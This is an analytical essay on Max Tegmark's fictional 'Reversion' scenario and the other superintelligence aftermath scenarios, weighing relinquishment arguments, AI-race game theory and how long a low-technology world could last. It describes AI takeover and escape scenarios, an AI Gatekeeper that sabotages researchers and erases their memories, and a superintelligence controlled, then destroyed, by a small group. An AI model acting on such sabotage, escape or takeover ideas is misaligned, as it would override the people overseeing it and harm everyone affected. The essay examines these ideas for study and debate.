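# Tegmark's "Reversion" scenario: giving up technology to avoid superintelligence

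## What Tegmark's Reversion scenario describes

Reversion is a fictional scenario in which humanity avoids superintelligence (general intelligence far beyond the human level) by losing all modern technology. *Life 3.0*, a popular book by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), includes it among twelve "AI aftermath scenarios" for how the race to human-level AI could turn out over the next 10,000 years. In Reversion, a small group that already controls a superintelligent AI kills most of humanity, erases modern technology, teaches the survivors to farm as people did in the early Middle Ages, and then destroys the AI.

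The twelve scenarios fill chapter 5 of the book, and Tegmark did not mean them as forecasts. He ends the previous chapter by calling "what will happen" a trick question. People could only wonder what would happen if aliens were on their way, but people who build an AI can influence the result, so he would rather they ask what should happen. Chapter 5 opens with seven questions for the reader, starting with whether there should be superintelligence at all. Others ask whether humans should still exist, who should be in control, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. Tegmark recommends writing down answers, reading the scenarios, and then checking whether the answers have changed.

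| Scenario | What happens | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads (minds copied into computers) and AIs coexist under property rights | Many |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | One, ruling |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live without property, on a guaranteed income | None |
| Gatekeeper | An AI exists only to stop anyone from building another | One, mostly passive |
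| Protector god | An AI quietly steers events toward human happiness | One, hidden |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine an AI and use what it invents | One, confined |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humanity | In control |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who accept them as heirs | In control |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans around, much as zoos keep pandas | In control |
| 1984 | A human-run surveillance state bans the research | None |
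| Reversion | Humanity goes back to early medieval technology | One, later destroyed |
| Self-destruction | Humanity drives itself extinct by other means | None |

Tegmark chose the twelve scenarios to span the range of hopes and fears he had found in the literature. He admits that many lack detail, and his friends and colleagues reached no consensus on which they liked. Because he asks readers what they want, Reversion's improbability matters less than whether the scenario is coherent and described accurately enough for them to judge it.

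### The plot

Reversion starts where the book's opening story ends. In that story, which the magazine Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*, a team inside a technology company called the Omegas secretly builds an AI named Prometheus. One Friday morning they set it to redesign its own software, and it soon becomes superintelligent. They use it to make a fortune from online piecework, then from films and inventions, and over the following years they buy, persuade and outmaneuver their way to control of the planet. The story ends without revealing what they intend to do with their power. In Chapter 5's benevolent-dictator scenario they hand control to Prometheus, and in Reversion they use Prometheus to get rid of technology.

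The Omegas begin with a worldwide propaganda campaign that romanticizes the simple farming life of 1,500 years ago. An engineered pandemic follows. The Omegas blame it on terrorists, but they have secretly targeted it to kill everyone who knows anything about science or technology. Tegmark uses the pandemic as a plot device and gives no further detail about it.

Tegmark writes that about 100 million people survive, but he doesn't give the number of dead. The world had about 7.6 billion people in 2017, so the Omegas kill about 7.5 billion, or 98.7 percent.

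Robots controlled by Prometheus then empty and raze the cities, using the excuse that crowds spread the disease. The survivors receive large tracts of the now plentiful land and are taught to farm, fish and hunt sustainably with only early medieval technology. Meanwhile, armies of robots clear away the factories, power lines and paved roads, and thwart anyone who tries to write down how modern technology worked or to rebuild it. Suppressing this knowledge is probably more important than the demolition, since a survivor's grandchild could do more with a manual than with a ruined factory. Tegmark does not specify how long the robots continue, only that they do so until the whole world has forgotten the technology, which presumably takes at least until the last people who remember electric light have died.

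After that, the robots dismantle one another until almost none remain, and a large thermonuclear explosion vaporizes the last few along with Prometheus. A ban on modern technology is no longer necessary because none is left. Tegmark estimates that the Omegas have given humanity more than a millennium without worries about AI or totalitarianism.

The plot leaves some things unexplained. Tegmark never mentions what happens to the Omegas, who know more about AI than anyone else alive and could undo the plan by surviving and sharing what they know. He also doesn't explain how they came to trust Prometheus with an army. In the opening story, they are so afraid it will escape that they keep it off the internet and refuse to build robotic construction facilities that it could control directly. In Reversion, it commands robots all over the world and then goes along with its own destruction. The scenario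 therefore needs a superintelligence that stays under control until it is destroyed, and Tegmark concedes elsewhere in the book that nobody yet knows how to build a self-improving AI that is guaranteed to keep its goals.

It also needs the Omegas' enormous head start. The economist Robin Hanson criticized this premise in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias ("foom" is slang for an AI rapidly redesigning itself to become far smarter). He notes that in the opening story, a small team that nobody sees as a threat takes its AI from below to above human level at AI programming within five hours. Within three days the system reads and writes like a person, without vast hardware or large records of how people performed the tasks before. No other team is close to matching it.

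Hanson objects that technology has mostly improved gradually, and that teams have usually had only modest leads over their rivals. He also sees no reason why an AI should first become generally intelligent and then pick up each particular skill with little effort. Human students mostly learn specific skills and are bad at applying them elsewhere. The nearest precedent he can think of is when humans first acquired the general abilities to talk, reason and copy one another, but even that did not happen suddenly, and humans then took roughly a million years to take over. Hanson accepts that a team with a fast enough method, kept secret for long enough, would stay ahead, but he argues that this is little evidence of how likely anyone is to find such a method.

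Tegmark has a partial answer, because he spends much of chapter 4 on slower transitions, which he thinks are more likely to end in many competing powers than in one. That may be enough for the book as a whole, but it weakens the case for Reversion, which works only if nobody stands outside it. If even one capable rival remained in another country, the Omegas would be disarming while that rival still had factories. In late 2026 the leading developers are close together. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A secret lead is harder to rule out, because Axios reported in November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones.

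### The one-line summary

Tegmark's table 5.1, which summarizes each scenario in a sentence or two, gives a much gentler picture of Reversion. There, humanity prevents superintelligence by going back to "a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish". *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) repeats that sentence word for word and offers the twelve summaries as a "quick cheatsheet". It was published on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded.

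That sentence leaves out that 7.5 billion people die, that the survivors have no say in how they live, and that a superintelligence carries out the plan. The Omegas already have a superintelligence and are making sure that nobody builds a second, but a reader would naturally assume that humanity turned back before building one.

Tegmark's table entry for Reversion reads like a move to the countryside, although the scenario kills nearly everyone. A one-line summary has to leave something out, but the same table keeps the ugly parts of other scenarios: the conquerors get rid of us, the 1984 entry has its Orwellian surveillance state, and self-destruction comes with nuclear and biotech mayhem. This is a real defect in a chapter that asks people to choose a future, because readers who rank the scenarios from the table are judging a different Reversion from the one Tegmark describes in the text.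 His summary at the end of the chapter comes a little closer. He attributes the absence of superintelligence to "deliberately forgetting the technology", though only the Omegas act deliberately, and most of the knowledge is lost because people die.

### How Amish is it?

The Amish are a Christian group with roots in the Anabaptist movement of sixteenth-century Europe, and outsiders know them best for their horses and buggies. North America had 421,200 Amish as of June 2026, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), and the number doubles about every 20 years. Almost all of that growth comes from large families whose children stay Amish.

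The Amish have not given up technology. They reject television, radio and personal computers but readily buy gas grills, shop tools and some farm equipment, according to Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013). Most groups refuse electricity from the public grid, yet people in some settlements run fans, cash registers and copy machines from batteries. *Amish Technology* (Wetmore, 2007) explains that the Amish require every technology they use to reinforce their tradition and religion as well as conform to them. Donald Kraybill, a leading scholar of the Amish quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way*, explains that they have a taboo on owning cars because horse-drawn travel keeps a community local and face-to-face.

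The members of each congregation decide such matters together. Twice a year, before communion, they review the church's mostly unwritten rules, and every baptized man and woman has an equal vote, as the historian Steven Nolt describes in *You hold the whole world in your hand*. The bishop can slow a change but cannot decide it alone. A congregation can also give up a technology its members already use. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, put in home telephones in the early 1900s and disconnected them together in 1910, after gossip on the lines caused a series of quarrels. Families still found telephones useful, so they then built shared booths at the ends of their lanes.

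Amish communities treat newer devices similarly. *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, by Lindsay Ems, draws on three years of research in Amish communities and describes a "black-box phone", a landline telephone with an attachment that connects it to the cellular network. It runs off a car's cigarette lighter and is deliberately awkward to carry. Building crews share it, everyone nearby can hear the conversation, and it cannot send texts or access the internet.

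Some Amish even use AI. Erik German's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*, published in New York Magazine in May 2026, describes business owners in Holmes County, Ohio. They use chatbots to write emails and draft contracts, as Harrison Dupré recounts in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*. The owner of a metal-fabrication company told the magazine that he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* estimates that at most a couple of thousand people in the settlement of around 40,000 use chatbots. One of them, whose church bans smartphones, called a chatbot from a flip phone.

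Hardly any of this Amish practice resembles Reversion. The Amish decide about one technology at a time and can change their minds, while the Omegas remove everything at once and make sure nobody remembers it. The Amish also rely on the high-technology country around them. They hire non-Amish drivers, distinguishing between using a car and owning one, and they sell to customers who order online. Consent is more complicated. Ems points out that Amish children get relatively little formal education and that shunning can devastate people the church expels. Still, people join the church as young adults, and the Amish children who don't join, 15 percent or fewer, have a modern society to go to. Reversion's survivors have no such society and do not know that anyone took it from them.

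Other writers on AI have used the Amish as an example for nearly the opposite purpose. Zuckerman (2024), in *The Amish approach to AI*, wants an "Amish-inspired conversation" about what people want these systems to do for them and whether the changes are worth the downsides, which requires people to know what the technology is.

The Amish comparison works better earlier in chapter 5, where Tegmark applies it to people living in the human-only zones of his libertarian utopia. These zones ban enhanced humans and machines with human-level intelligence or above. Groups of humans set them up by agreeing not to sell land there to non-humans. The inhabitants adopt the occasional machine invention that they can understand and reproduce, and they live more comfortably than most people do today. The Amish, similarly, are at least as well off as they were in old times, although the society around them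 has grown far richer. The benevolent dictator's world has a similar "traditional sector", where people live off the land without fear of famine or disease and may leave if they like.

The Amish label fits these places much better than it fits Reversion, but they don't prevent superintelligence. The human-only zones share the planet with enormous machine zones full of superintelligent AIs, and a superintelligence set up the traditional sector. The real Amish have also never tried to stop their neighbors from inventing things.

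## How Reversion compares with the other ways of preventing superintelligence

Five of Tegmark's twelve scenarios end with no superintelligence, or with a single one that guards against others. Apart from extinction, Reversion is the most destructive of the five, so it needs some advantage over the rest to be worth considering.

| Scenario | What prevents superintelligence | What has to continue | Technology left | What could end it |
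|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | An AI with that one purpose | The AI's goal and its surveillance | Very advanced, including robots slightly less intelligent than people | A flaw in the AI's goal, or human extinction, which it would not prevent |
| 1984 | A worldwide state run by humans | Surveillance, censorship and a research ban | Roughly today's | Collapse or reform of the state |
| Reversion | The Omegas, then ignorance | Nothing, once the robots are gone | Early medieval | Rediscovery or a natural disaster |
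| Egalitarian utopia | A lack of incentives | Free goods and a guaranteed income | Very advanced, including brain implants and uploads | Ordinary technical progress |
| Self-destruction | Human extinction | Nothing | None | Nothing |

Self-destruction is on the list only because humanity would go extinct before building superintelligence. Tegmark includes it as a warning about nuclear war and doomsday weapons, not as an option.

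The egalitarian utopia comes from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*. Robots build whatever people ask for from free designs, and everyone's income is high enough that hardly anybody tries to earn more. In his chapter summary, Tegmark says there is no superintelligence because people lack incentives to build it. That explanation is weak, because he also repeats Brain's point that people invent things out of curiosity and for the admiration of their peers, and that they invent more once they stop worrying about money. In a world full of free time and free computers, somebody would presumably try to build a superintelligence for similar reasons.

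Tegmark more or less admits this. He says the novel doesn't explain why there is no superintelligence, and he describes how one might emerge. People connect their brains to a network called Vertebrane, and some of them live almost entirely in virtual reality. Uploading those people would be a natural next step, and an uploaded mind has no skull to limit its growth. So the egalitarian utopia hasn't produced superintelligence yet, but it doesn't really prevent it.

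Tegmark's remedy is Gatekeeper, an idea he credits to his colleague Anthony Aguirre. People build one superintelligence whose only goal is to stop anyone from building another, with as little interference as possible. It might begin by spreading ideas in favor of human self-determination. If researchers carried on anyway, it would discourage them, then distract them, then sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their memories of it. Everyone else could go on living in the egalitarian utopia. But Gatekeeper would permanently limit technology, so humanity could never settle other star systems if doing so takes superintelligence.

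### The 1984 scenario

In the 1984 scenario, humans rather than an AI prevent superintelligence. Tegmark starts from the understandable thought that technology is already pretty good, so we could stop here. A worldwide surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research and otherwise keeps things much as they are.

He illustrates how such a state could work by quoting Wolfgang Schmidt, a former lieutenant colonel in the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Schmidt's department could tap only forty phones at a time, so it had to drop one whenever it added another. A modern state could record every call, email, web search and card payment on Earth, and track everyone through their phones and facial-recognition cameras. Software far less capable than human-level AI could then identify suspects. Much of this equipment already exists, so the state's founders would have to do little more than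 switch it on.

A bureaucracy holds power rather than any one person, and no individual can change its rules. Citizens use the surveillance technology to keep one another in check. The state deletes the idea of superintelligence from the historical record, so most people don't know what they are missing. The occasional people who dream of a more open society survive only by keeping quiet about it.

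Tegmark has this state survive for many millennia, which is hard to reconcile with his remarks about governing a confined AI. He observes there that most organizations fall apart within years or decades, that only the Catholic Church has lasted two thousand years, and that nobody has yet designed a government that would last many thousands of years. Surveillance protects a regime from its opponents but does less to protect it from incompetent successors or from officials whose goals gradually change.

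### Why Tegmark thinks giving up technology takes a world state

Tegmark brings in this grim state because he thinks it is the only viable way to achieve broad relinquishment, meaning that humanity deliberately gives up most new technology. His argument has four steps:

1. A transformative technology makes the groups that use it richer and more powerful.
2. If giving it up is voluntary, some nation or group will keep it.
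3. Those who keep it eventually become strong enough to take over those who gave it up.
4. Relinquishment therefore lasts only if someone can stop every group on Earth, which takes a global totalitarian state.

His example is the First Opium War, which he dates to 1839. The Chinese had invented gunpowder, but the Europeans had developed firearms more aggressively, and Britain won. The war is good evidence that a country that falls behind in weapons can end up at a rival's mercy. It isn't evidence of whether an enforced relinquishment agreement would hold, because China and Britain had no agreement to give up guns and no inspections to enforce one.

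Tegmark's argument is weakest where it concludes that a ban would require totalitarianism, because the amount of surveillance needed depends on what the ban covers. Enriching uranium is easier to detect than writing a program, since it takes a large plant rather than a laptop. Tegmark's conclusion seems right for a ban on most new technology, which would require a government to watch every workshop and laboratory in the world. But inspectors might be enough to enforce a ban on a single technology that needs conspicuous equipment.

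People had been arguing about this since 2000, when Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would give small groups enormous destructive power, whereas nuclear weapons had required a government. He called for giving up the most dangerous research, particularly on things that copy themselves, and wanted scientists to refuse to do it.

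Max More's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) argued that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so it could hardly expect every company, government and hidden group to leave useful technologies alone. More called voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy and thought that coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". Tegmark described the same dilemma seventeen years later. Bess's *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020) is more sympathetic to restraint. Bess wants humanity to hold off building strong AI until it is reliably safe, but he thinks the pressure of arms races will be hard to resist and sees little reason in history to expect success.

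Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, did not accept that the race was unstoppable. They argued that technological prophets have tunnel vision, which hides the ways society changes a technology's course and so makes a future driven by technology look unavoidable.

Tegmark cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, and the engineer K. Eric Drexler as sharing his conclusion. Kurzweil does agree that only a worldwide totalitarian system could halt technological progress, but he offers this as a reason not to try. He thinks suppression would drive research underground, where the dangerous applications would come to dominate. He had already made much the same argument to Joy in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), which called the developments inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and oversight.

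Kurzweil also rejects giving up even one whole field, such as nanotechnology. He considers that broad relinquishment and says it won't work, because nanotechnology grows out of countless separate projects to make things smaller. But he accepts "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment. His favorite precedent is the ten-month moratorium on gene splicing in the 1970s, which ended with safety rules that he says biologists have strictly followed.

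Drexler (1986), in *Engines Of Creation*, supports the premises about competition. He describes a world with "no automatic brakes" on technology, in which states develop AI and self-replicating machines for military power, and he thinks it futile for Western protest movements to try to stop this. But he treats totalitarianism mainly as a danger that the technology brings. A state with advanced AI could listen to everyone, and a state with capable robots would no longer need its workers and could kill them. He therefore wants to keep oppressive states from taking the lead.

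The whole argument depends on whether the technology rewards those who keep it. British guns did, because British sailors could control them. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a country that builds one in defiance of a ban gains nothing and may die with everyone else. Tegmark's argument is strong for useful technologies, which most are, and weakest for superintelligence, the subject of his chapter.

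### Does Reversion escape the argument?

Tegmark introduces Reversion as a way to escape the perils of technology "without succumbing to stagnant totalitarianism". Defection would be impossible, and so wouldn't need to be forbidden, because people can't hold on to a technology they have never heard of. Once the knowledge is gone, no policing is needed and the robots can be removed too.

This holds only if one ignores the time before the robots leave. Until then, Reversion is a much worse tyranny than the 1984 state, though a temporary one. The robots control people more completely than that state does, which is permanent but lets everyone keep their cities and most of their technology.

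Afterwards, the defection argument applies again. The survivors' descendants have land and quarrel with their neighbors. The first community to rediscover better steel or gunpowder gains an advantage over the others, much as Britain had over China. Each step helps immediately, so technology can advance toward computers without anyone aiming for them.

Under Reversion, no world state, treaty or inspector stops later generations from redeveloping the technology. Because the Omegas erased the history, nobody knows why stopping might be a good idea, whereas a present-day government considering a ban on superintelligence at least knows what it would be banning. All of Tegmark's premises still hold under Reversion, which only delays their consequences until people rediscover the technology.

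### Why destroy Prometheus?

Reversion compares even less favorably with Gatekeeper. Prometheus obeys the Omegas even when they order its destruction, so they could give it Gatekeeper's goal instead. They would get protection with no time limit, keep modern medicine, and have no reason to kill anybody.

They may trust themselves but not their successors. That would be a reason not to keep Prometheus as a servant, but not much of a reason not to make it a Gatekeeper. In discussing a confined AI, Tegmark warns that its controllers' noble goals may turn into horrible ones within a few generations, and a group that feared its own heirs might prefer to leave them nothing to control. But a Gatekeeper needs no controllers, because its makers fix its goal at the start.

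A better reply is that the Omegas may not trust the machine in the long run. They might be fairly confident that Prometheus will follow orders for a few decades while they watch it, and still have no idea whether it would keep one goal through thousands of years of self-improvement. Tegmark thinks breakout is hard to prevent, and the risk accumulates for as long as the AI exists. Destroying the AI ends that risk. This seems to be a real reason to destroy it, although the Omegas still take much of the risk at the start, when Prometheus has its army.

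They might also worry about nuclear weapons. A Gatekeeper wouldn't prevent a nuclear war, since it only stops rival superintelligences. Tegmark calculates that even if the chance of an accidental nuclear war were only one in a thousand per year, the chance of at least one within 10,000 years would be about 99.995 percent. Reversion removes the bombs along with other advanced technology, at least for a while. But the Omegas could have Prometheus dismantle the bombs without also destroying useful things like hospitals.

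A Gatekeeper permanently prevents superintelligence, while Reversion gives a later civilization another chance to decide whether to build it. That civilization would have no memory of the first attempt.

The Omegas can justify destroying Prometheus, but anyone with modern technology could then build another, so they must choose between a world state and a world without technology. Reversion makes sense to someone with the peculiar combination of beliefs that neither an AI nor a government can be trusted to prevent superintelligence for centuries, but that an AI can be trusted with a worldwide army for several decades.

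### Bans on superintelligence alone

Recent proposals are much narrower than Reversion. In October 2025, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Critics responded with the defection argument that if America stops, China wins.

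*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests that argument with game theory. Aguirre and Risto Uuk, who co-wrote it, are affiliated with Tegmark's institute. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its superintelligence escapes control and ruins both states. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely.

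A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage (at W = 1 the winner takes all). An uncontrolled superintelligence harms each state by C, which can be larger than 1. When technological uncertainty, σ, is low, the more capable state almost always wins, and a burst of racing has more effect on the outcome.

If the rival is pausing, a state does best to pause as well when

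C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

If the rival is racing, it does best to pause when

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Here s is 0.85, the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, B is (1 − s)/σ, and q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. For two equally capable states, q is one half, and the formulas give these thresholds:

| Setting | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
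|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does. In between, each state pauses only if it expects the other to, so the result depends on whether they trust each other. A government that took catastrophe to mean extinction should put this ratio, C, far above 9, because its people would lose much more from extinction than they would gain from supremacy.

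Unequal states are more of a problem, because the one that is behind is more tempted to break a moratorium. Suppose one state has a capability lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, so that it would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader then pauses once C passes about 1.4, even if its rival races, but the rival keeps racing against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.6.

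So stopping can be in a state's own interest, and the defection premise doesn't always hold. But governments may not see it that way. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, summits and new government safety institutes. This is the least convincing part of their case, because worried voters and summit declarations don't show that a government would give up a lead. President Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in January 2025. They also expect that adding more countries to the model would make a stable moratorium less likely.

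The model is also a poor guide to permanent bans, because even when both states pause, one of them eventually wins and builds a perfectly safe superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues' "moratorium" is therefore a slower and safer route to superintelligence, while the 1984 state bans superintelligence forever and Reversion tries to make everyone forget it.

Enforcement is a separate difficulty. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips, check what their owners use them for, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. People could keep using today's AI applications.

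Inspectors can do a lot of this without spying on ordinary citizens, because large-scale training takes big data centers full of specialized chips. But the draft would also ban research that advances toward more general AI, which is much harder to inspect than data centers. If better methods let people train dangerous systems on fewer chips, inspectors would also have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. A narrow ban could therefore gradually become more like the 1984 scenario.

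Tegmark's support for a ban doesn't seem to contradict his book. His explicit claim there was about broad relinquishment, while the Statement asks people to give up only superintelligence, and only until certain conditions are met. He has also made clear that he wants to keep other technology. In his October 2024 essay "The Hopium Wars", he argued for building "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals.

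But the 1984 state also bans only certain kinds of AI research. And the reason Tegmark gives in the book, that defectors overtake those who relinquish "a transformative technology", applies to a single technology as well as to many. So in 2017 he seems to have thought that even a narrow ban would need a police state, at least if it was to be permanent.

The difference is that Tegmark no longer expects a defector to gain lasting power. In the 2024 essay he calls the race to build human-level AI a suicide race, and he expects the United States and China to restrain their own companies to protect themselves. If he is right, the defection argument fails at its first step. But if someone did find a way to control a superintelligence, as the Omegas do, the gain from cheating would be enormous, and a ban would need the kind of enforcement that worried him in 2017.

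## How long a low-technology world could last

Tegmark says that Reversion would give humanity "over a millennium", but he offers no calculation for this. He also says that it probably can't last indefinitely "without humanity either going high-tech or going extinct".

His figure fits European history, though he may not have based it on that. The survivors farm as people did around the year 500. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, and James Watt had a much better one by 1776. The economist Wim Naudé dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700 in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026). The move from early medieval farming to industry, which has happened only once, therefore took roughly 1,250 years. Serious worry about AI came more than two centuries after Watt, so at the same pace the survivors' descendants would have about 1,500 years before they faced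 superintelligence again.

One case is weak evidence of how long a second attempt would take. In a draft on recovery from collapse, written in 2019 and 2020, Luisa Rodriguez found no consensus among scholars on whether Britain industrialized early or late. She later published the draft with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. Some scholars think a growing population with money to spend is enough, in which case Rome or China might have industrialized first. The economic historian Eric Jones sees the beginnings of an industrial revolution in China between 960 and 1127, when people there had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery. If it had continued, the gap between the year 500 and industrialization would have been closer to 600 years than 1,250. Other scholars think industry needed a rare combination of coal, colonies, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention.

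The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, thinks Rome was never close to an industrial revolution, and his account of Britain's involves a lot of coincidence. The first steam engines wasted so much fuel that they were only worth running at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. Britain had deep coal mines to pump out because its people had cut down most of their forests and then used up the surface coal. Once engines had improved, Britain also had a use for them in its huge textile industry, which was short of thread and, from 1765, had a machine that could spin many threads at once. Devereaux argues that the Romans couldn't have built Newcomen's engine from his plans without developing new technologies or casting every part in bronze, and that they would have had no profitable use for it.

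If he is right, the robots' campaign against written records may delay the return of industry less than it seems to, because early medieval farmers couldn't do much with a steam engine manual. But industry could still easily take more than 1,250 years to return.

### The Roman precedent

Tegmark notes that reversion has happened before "to a lesser extent". He says some technologies that were widespread in the Roman Empire were largely forgotten for about a millennium, until the Renaissance. This is fair for western Europe and for particular skills, such as making Roman concrete, but misleading about ancient knowledge in general. The eastern half of the empire, Byzantium, lasted until 1453, and its scribes kept copying Greek texts. Scholars in Baghdad translated Euclid, Ptolemy and Galen into Arabic and built on their work. Western Europeans were translating Arabic versions into Latin by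 the twelfth century, well before the Renaissance.

Western Europeans also kept inventing things. Devereaux points out that the Romans spun thread with drop spindles, whereas medieval Europeans had the spinning wheel. By Newcomen's time, European rulers had spent three centuries trying to build better cannon. A cannon is a strong cylinder with one end plugged, so this work also helped people make steam engines.

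Rome is a poor guide to how long Reversion would last, because western Europeans got much of their lost knowledge back from neighbors who had never lost it. Reversion's survivors would have no such neighbors. But medieval Europeans didn't have to recover all of the Romans' knowledge before they could go further than the Romans had.

### What speeds recovery up or slows it down

Most research on recovery is about accidental collapses, and some of it is much more optimistic than Tegmark. In *Update on civilizational collapse research*, Ladish (2020) expects most collapses to be temporary, with full recovery taking between a few decades and a couple of centuries, and thinks that help from governments would matter most. Rodriguez's best guess is that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years even if survivors had to return to hunting and gathering, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000 years.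 Both guesses assume that survivors would rebuild 3 to 90 times faster than their ancestors built, because they would have books, engines to take apart, and memories of how things worked.

The Omegas remove nearly all of these advantages, so Rodriguez's starting assumption is more relevant. She guesses that industry appears about 10,000 years after farming on average, with a 90 percent range of 500 to 30,000 years. She uses an exponential distribution, which assumes the chance of industrializing is the same every year, however much people have already learned. This would give early medieval farmers only about a 10 percent chance of industrializing within 1,000 years. That is probably too low, because they already have iron tools and watermills, which the first farmers lacked. But the estimate still shows how much Tegmark's figure depends on Europe's pace having been typical.

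Fuel is another reason to expect a slower second attempt. Newcomen's engine pumped water out of mines that were already deep, so people who had only deep coal left would need good pumps before they could reach the fuel that had originally made pumps worth improving. Some shallow coal remains, so this is more likely to delay industrialization than prevent it. In an essay summarized by Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, the astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell asked whether people could industrialize without any fossil fuels and answered "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". He suggests burning wood for heat and using renewable energy for electricity, which would work only for a fairly small population that still knew how to build efficient turbines. After Reversion, the population would be small but would lack that knowledge. The philosopher William MacAskill (2022)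 recommended Dartnell's essay as one of the few detailed treatments of recovery he knew of, so these estimates come from a very small literature.

It is less clear whether the survivors' descendants could get enough metal. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, says people have used up much of the easily accessible ore, but refined metal in ruins might be easier to use than ore was, since people would only have to melt it. The supply of scrap depends on what the robots do with the steel from the razed cities, which Tegmark doesn't mention. If they bury it deeply or scatter it, the descendants will have little accessible ore or scrap.

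Population probably matters less. A hundred million people is about half the usual estimates of world population in the year 500, and a smaller population produces fewer new ideas. But the survivors would have plenty of land, and at half a percent growth a year, their numbers would double in about 140 years. Jehn cites a study of the past 30,000 years in which most population declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse.

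A warmer climate could matter much more. Rodriguez became more pessimistic after writing her draft, mainly because extreme global warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to current levels. The Omegas might end industrial emissions, but the carbon dioxide already in the air would remain.

A low-technology society might stay that way. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) worked out ten possible futures for the next 1,000 years, and in two of them civilization has collapsed into a stable state. They think up to nine of the ten could last much longer than 1,000 years. However, they chose futures that were internally consistent and made no claim about how likely any of them was.

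Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, then simulated the ten futures year by year. In their model, a society uses up a stock of resources, collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, waits, and starts again with part of the stock restored. The fraction restored and the speed at which people use resources up affected the results most. This supports the worry about coal and ore, but it doesn't show how long recovery takes, because Blanco and colleagues chose the waiting times to suit each future. The longest was typically about a century, which would be far too short for Reversion.

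### Forgetting how to farm

Tegmark thinks clever planning could make a reversion last longer, and he contrasts this with the "Seldon Plan" in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* trilogy. In those novels, the mathematician Hari Seldon foresees the fall of a galactic empire and sets up a colony of scholars to preserve its knowledge, so that the dark age will last 1,000 years instead of 30,000. The Omegas want a long dark age, and Tegmark suggests erasing all knowledge of agriculture to get one.

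Jehn's estimates show why this would help. He divides the path from foraging to industry into three stages:

- **Foraging to established farming** takes about 2,000 years, going by the archaeology of the Near East.
- **Early farming to a complex pre-industrial state** takes about 2,500 years. This comes from a study of 23 regional histories.
- **Pre-industrial to industrial society** takes about 500 years, judging by how the share of people working in farming fell.

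Early medieval farmers are already well into the second stage. Foragers would have to go through all three, and Jehn estimates this would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500.

These figures assume favorable conditions. Humans lived for about 200,000 years before they built any civilization, and Jehn suspects the first stage may be unlikely to happen again. Rodriguez is more confident, because people in several separate regions took up farming around the same time, after the last glacial period. This suggests that an unstable climate had kept them from farming earlier. If so, foragers in a climate like today's would probably start farming again within thousands of years rather than hundreds of thousands.

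The Omegas would also need to get rid of the crops and livestock. Otherwise, anyone who found wheat growing wild would benefit from thousands of years of breeding. Foraging feeds far fewer people than farming, so most of the 100 million survivors would then starve. Tegmark mentions the idea only in passing and doesn't discuss this consequence.

### Natural extinction

The other way Reversion could end is that a natural disaster kills everyone first. Tegmark calls low-tech humanity a "defenseless sitting duck" for the next giant asteroid or similar disaster. He is right, but these events are rare.

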